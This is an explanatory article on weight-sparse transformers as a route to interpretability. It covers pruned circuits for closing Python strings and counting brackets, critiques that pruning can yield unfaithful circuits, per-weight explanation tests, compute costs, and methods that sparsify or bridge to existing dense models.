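In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is non-zero. Each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the list that the layers revise), so training can spread a concept over hundreds of channels and neurons. A neuron with only a few connections can't read or write a concept spread that widely, so limiting connections pushes training to keep each concept in one place.

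The model starts out dense. After each training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, it keeps fewer and fewer weights. A connection can come back if a later step gives it a large enough weight. The algorithm also allows only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

Only a few of a transcoder's features are active at once, but each can still have small weights on many others. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that setting most weights to zero guarantees that each part interacts with few others.

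To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, the correct continuation is ".add" if a variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons, single channels in an attention layer, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes.

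They find the circuit by pruning, a second round of training that leaves the weights alone and learns only which nodes to keep. It minimises:

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times (\text{number of nodes kept})$$

The task loss measures how badly the model predicts the right continuation, and λ is a penalty for each node, like the penalty for each input in a scoring system. A removed node stays fixed at its average activation over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The researchers prune until they have the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

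### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw on a whiteboard.

1. The token for the opening quote writes to the residual stream, using different channels for single and double quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of quote. The other, the type classifier, is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
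3. A later attention head uses the detector to find the quote and copies the classifier's value to the end of the text.
4. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value a single one.

The third step depends on how attention works. Each token offers a key and a value, and the last token has a query. The head gives each token a share of its attention proportional to e raised to the power of query times key, then adds up the values in those proportions. In this circuit, the query is roughly constant, the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. With an invented query of 1, the text `print("hello` might give:

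| Token | Key (detector) | Value (classifier) | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `("` | 5 | +1 | 98.7% |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The head's output is about +0.99, so the model closes the string with a double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the output would have been −0.99.

Gao and colleagues found that the model can still do the task when they remove everything except the circuit, and that it fails when they remove only the circuit. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges of its two neurons and the attention head's two channels, so the explanation doesn't cover the other 32. The description is also slightly simplified. Holding the query constant on all kinds of Python text did about 18% as much damage as removing the head's output completely, so the query must carry some information outside this task.

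### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a list with "]" if it is flat or "]]" if it is a list inside another list. The model needs to know how deeply nested the list is, and the circuit estimates this in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a bracket detector.
2. An attention head with a query close to zero gives every token the same share of attention. Its output is therefore the average of the detector over the whole text, which is proportional to the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. The head writes this average to a channel that represents list depth.
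3. A second attention head reads the list depth and responds only if it is above a threshold. Its response makes "]]" more likely.

An average is a poor way to count, because it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose that the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
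| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |

These figures are invented, but Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in their model. It output "]" for nested lists that were long enough, and an unmatched bracket in a comment made it close a flat list with "]]". Both the full and pruned models made the mistakes on long lists, and these mistakes closely followed the value of the list-depth channel.

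Such a prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the model might have handled long lists perfectly well, which would have shown the researchers' explanation to be wrong. Someone who looked at texts that activate the channel might well have called it "list depth", a fitting name. From that name alone, a reader would expect the model to be able to count brackets in a list of any length. The prediction that length matters follows only from the mechanism, which is an average.

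Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. The dense models may also take an average, but small models could struggle with long lists for other reasons. The researchers had traced the list-depth channel only in the sparse model, so the mistake supports the explanation of that model better than it supports any claim about the dense ones.

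### What is compact and what has a name

Sparse models have compact circuits, at least for individual tasks. Averaged over the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same overall loss. Making a model sparser without changing its size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both.

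Most parts of the simplest circuits have a name that fits, such as "quote detector". Other concepts are spread over several nodes that also do other jobs, especially in harder tasks. A name can also leave out how strongly a node responds. For example, the list-depth channel has different values outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested one, so knowing that it is active isn't enough to determine the depth.

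A person can follow every step the model takes to close a string, but cannot follow the whole model this way. Even the bracket circuit is simplified. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out another 59 neurons and attention channels with 1,217 more edges. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without a task to guide the search. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

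### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A pruned circuit is a kind of surrogate for the original model, because most of its nodes are held at fixed values, so it too can be unfaithful. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than a dense model's, but the pruning results were less reassuring about faithfulness.

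One task was to continue sentences like "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she", and about ten nodes were enough to do it. Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. There was no reason for the model to have learnt this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. With so many nodes to choose from, pruning can apparently build a circuit for a task the model never learnt.

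Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to female names in the pruned circuit but to male names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model it focused on the name.

A third test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Drori pruned the same model 100 times, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of them had learnt this shortcut and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of these same-gender sentences, so it can't have been using the shortcut.

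Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is. This criticism may not fully apply to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which may have made the problem worse. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted the full model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, the kind of test that the shortcut circuits failed. Most of the 20 circuits have no such evidence. Gao and colleagues write that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which removed nodes take values from other, randomly chosen texts.

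A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove. A circuit that works only because certain removals cancel out would then fail. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use this idea to explain a dense model with 67 million parameters. They split its weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights, and train the parts so that removing those a given input doesn't need preserves the output, even when an adversary chooses the removals. They could then edit the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

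### Explaining one weight at a time

The hand-drawn circuits cover a tiny part of each model, and the researchers picked tasks that looked simple. A study from July 2026, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, instead examines how many individual weights have a short explanation that holds for all kinds of text.

The test begins by setting one weight to zero and recording where the model's predictions change. A language model looks at those places and writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the word is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers then remove the weight everywhere in new text except where the rule applies, and calculate how much of the damage this undoes:

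$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the rule} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss without the weight} - \text{original loss}}$$

If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 90%. A rule passes only if restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the increase, and restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than 25%. The rule may apply to at most half of the text, so "always" isn't an acceptable explanation.

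In the first version of the study, 17% to 35% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. In a stricter version, which discarded rules that might have passed by luck on one sample of text, the share was 12% to 31% for the sparse models and close to zero for the dense ones. These shares can change by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but they were higher for the sparse models every time.

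These results are good evidence that sparse training makes a model more decomposable, though most of its non-zero weights still have no explanation. Some weights probably failed the test because the rules, which were mostly based on one or two words, were too simple to express a condition such as "inside an open string". Passing the test shows when a weight matters but not what it does. The analysis of the string-closing circuit explains both, but for only nine weights.

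One neuron in the study responds mainly to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. "Detects digits" is a fair name for the neuron, but it leaves out these differences.

### What it costs

On tables of data, a transparent model often gives up little accuracy, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. One reason is that AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't easily skip zeros. On an Nvidia H100 chip, the circuits built for dense multiplication are about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip.

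Understanding the models is slow as well. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day, even though the team had chosen them because they looked simple. At that rate, all 20 tasks would take about a month, and a useful language model can do far more than 20 things.

Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao's team doesn't expect to train leading models this way. In a forum post about the work, they say their main goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and that such a model could help researchers develop a general theory of how language models think.

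### Bridges to a dense model

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They connected the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations at that point into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

The sparse model and the bridges are trained together. Besides predicting text, they should produce translated activations close to the other model's real ones, and a calculation that starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other should still end with the dense model's output. Like a transcoder, the sparse model therefore has to match the dense model layer by layer. Training covers only calculations that cross once, although a calculation could cross many times.

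The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. They gave the dense and sparse models a string that opened with a double quote, then changed one channel in the sparse model to represent a single quote. When they applied this change to the dense model through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that shows whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction moved in the right direction, but less sharply.

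Both tests show that the bridge can find where the dense model stores a piece of information, but not that the dense model calculates it in the same way as the sparse model. A dense model could recognise the quote with hundreds of neurons instead of two, and the same change would still work. The researchers picked the two channels by hand and call the results preliminary. For larger models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

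### Making an existing model sparse

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a cheaper way to get a sparse version of a dense model. They replace each weight matrix W with the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

This puts a new set of units between the inputs and outputs of W. Each unit reads from the inputs that have non-zero weights in its column of A and writes to the outputs that have non-zero weights in its row of B. Researchers fit A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a small sample of text. They can then look for circuits among the new units.

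Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both models had 26.8 million non-zero weights in these layers.

| Method | Text used (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition, then fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the start | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

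The fine-tuned version predicted text as well as the model trained from the start, using less than 1% of the data. On two of four tasks, the circuits were about equally good, and on the other two only the decomposition yielded circuits whose removal clearly hurt performance. But these models keep about a third of their weights, rather than 1 in 1,000, so their units have many more connections to explain. The fine-tuning also trains the model to predict text, not to copy GPT-2, so its low loss doesn't show how closely it matches GPT-2.

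The largest model they tested was Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion parameters, and they replaced only one of its matrices. The circuits again needed fewer connections than those from a transcoder. Yan and colleagues warn that the new units aren't always independent and don't always have a single meaning. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) go further in *Weights Read and Write Features*, where they say this kind of decomposition has limited interpretability. Their alternative ties each part of a weight matrix to a learned feature, and they tried it on single matrices from models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one test, a language model had to spot which of five texts didn't belong to a given part. It succeeded 62% of the time with their method on Gemma 2 2B, but 20%, the same as guessing, with the method that Bushnaq and colleagues had used on their much smaller model.

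Other researchers have made only parts of a model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes more than 99.6% of the attention connections between tokens in existing models with up to 7 billion parameters, without making the models worse at predicting text. The resulting circuits had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer edges. This makes it much easier to see which tokens exchange information, but the MLP layers are as dense as before.

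Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each MLP layer in their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but at most eight are active at a time. For the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons gave "eat" 95% as much probability as the full model did. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons did as well, and the median size was 12 neurons. These circuits are about as small as the one for closing strings, but each explains a single prediction, while OpenAI's circuits have to work for every example of a task.
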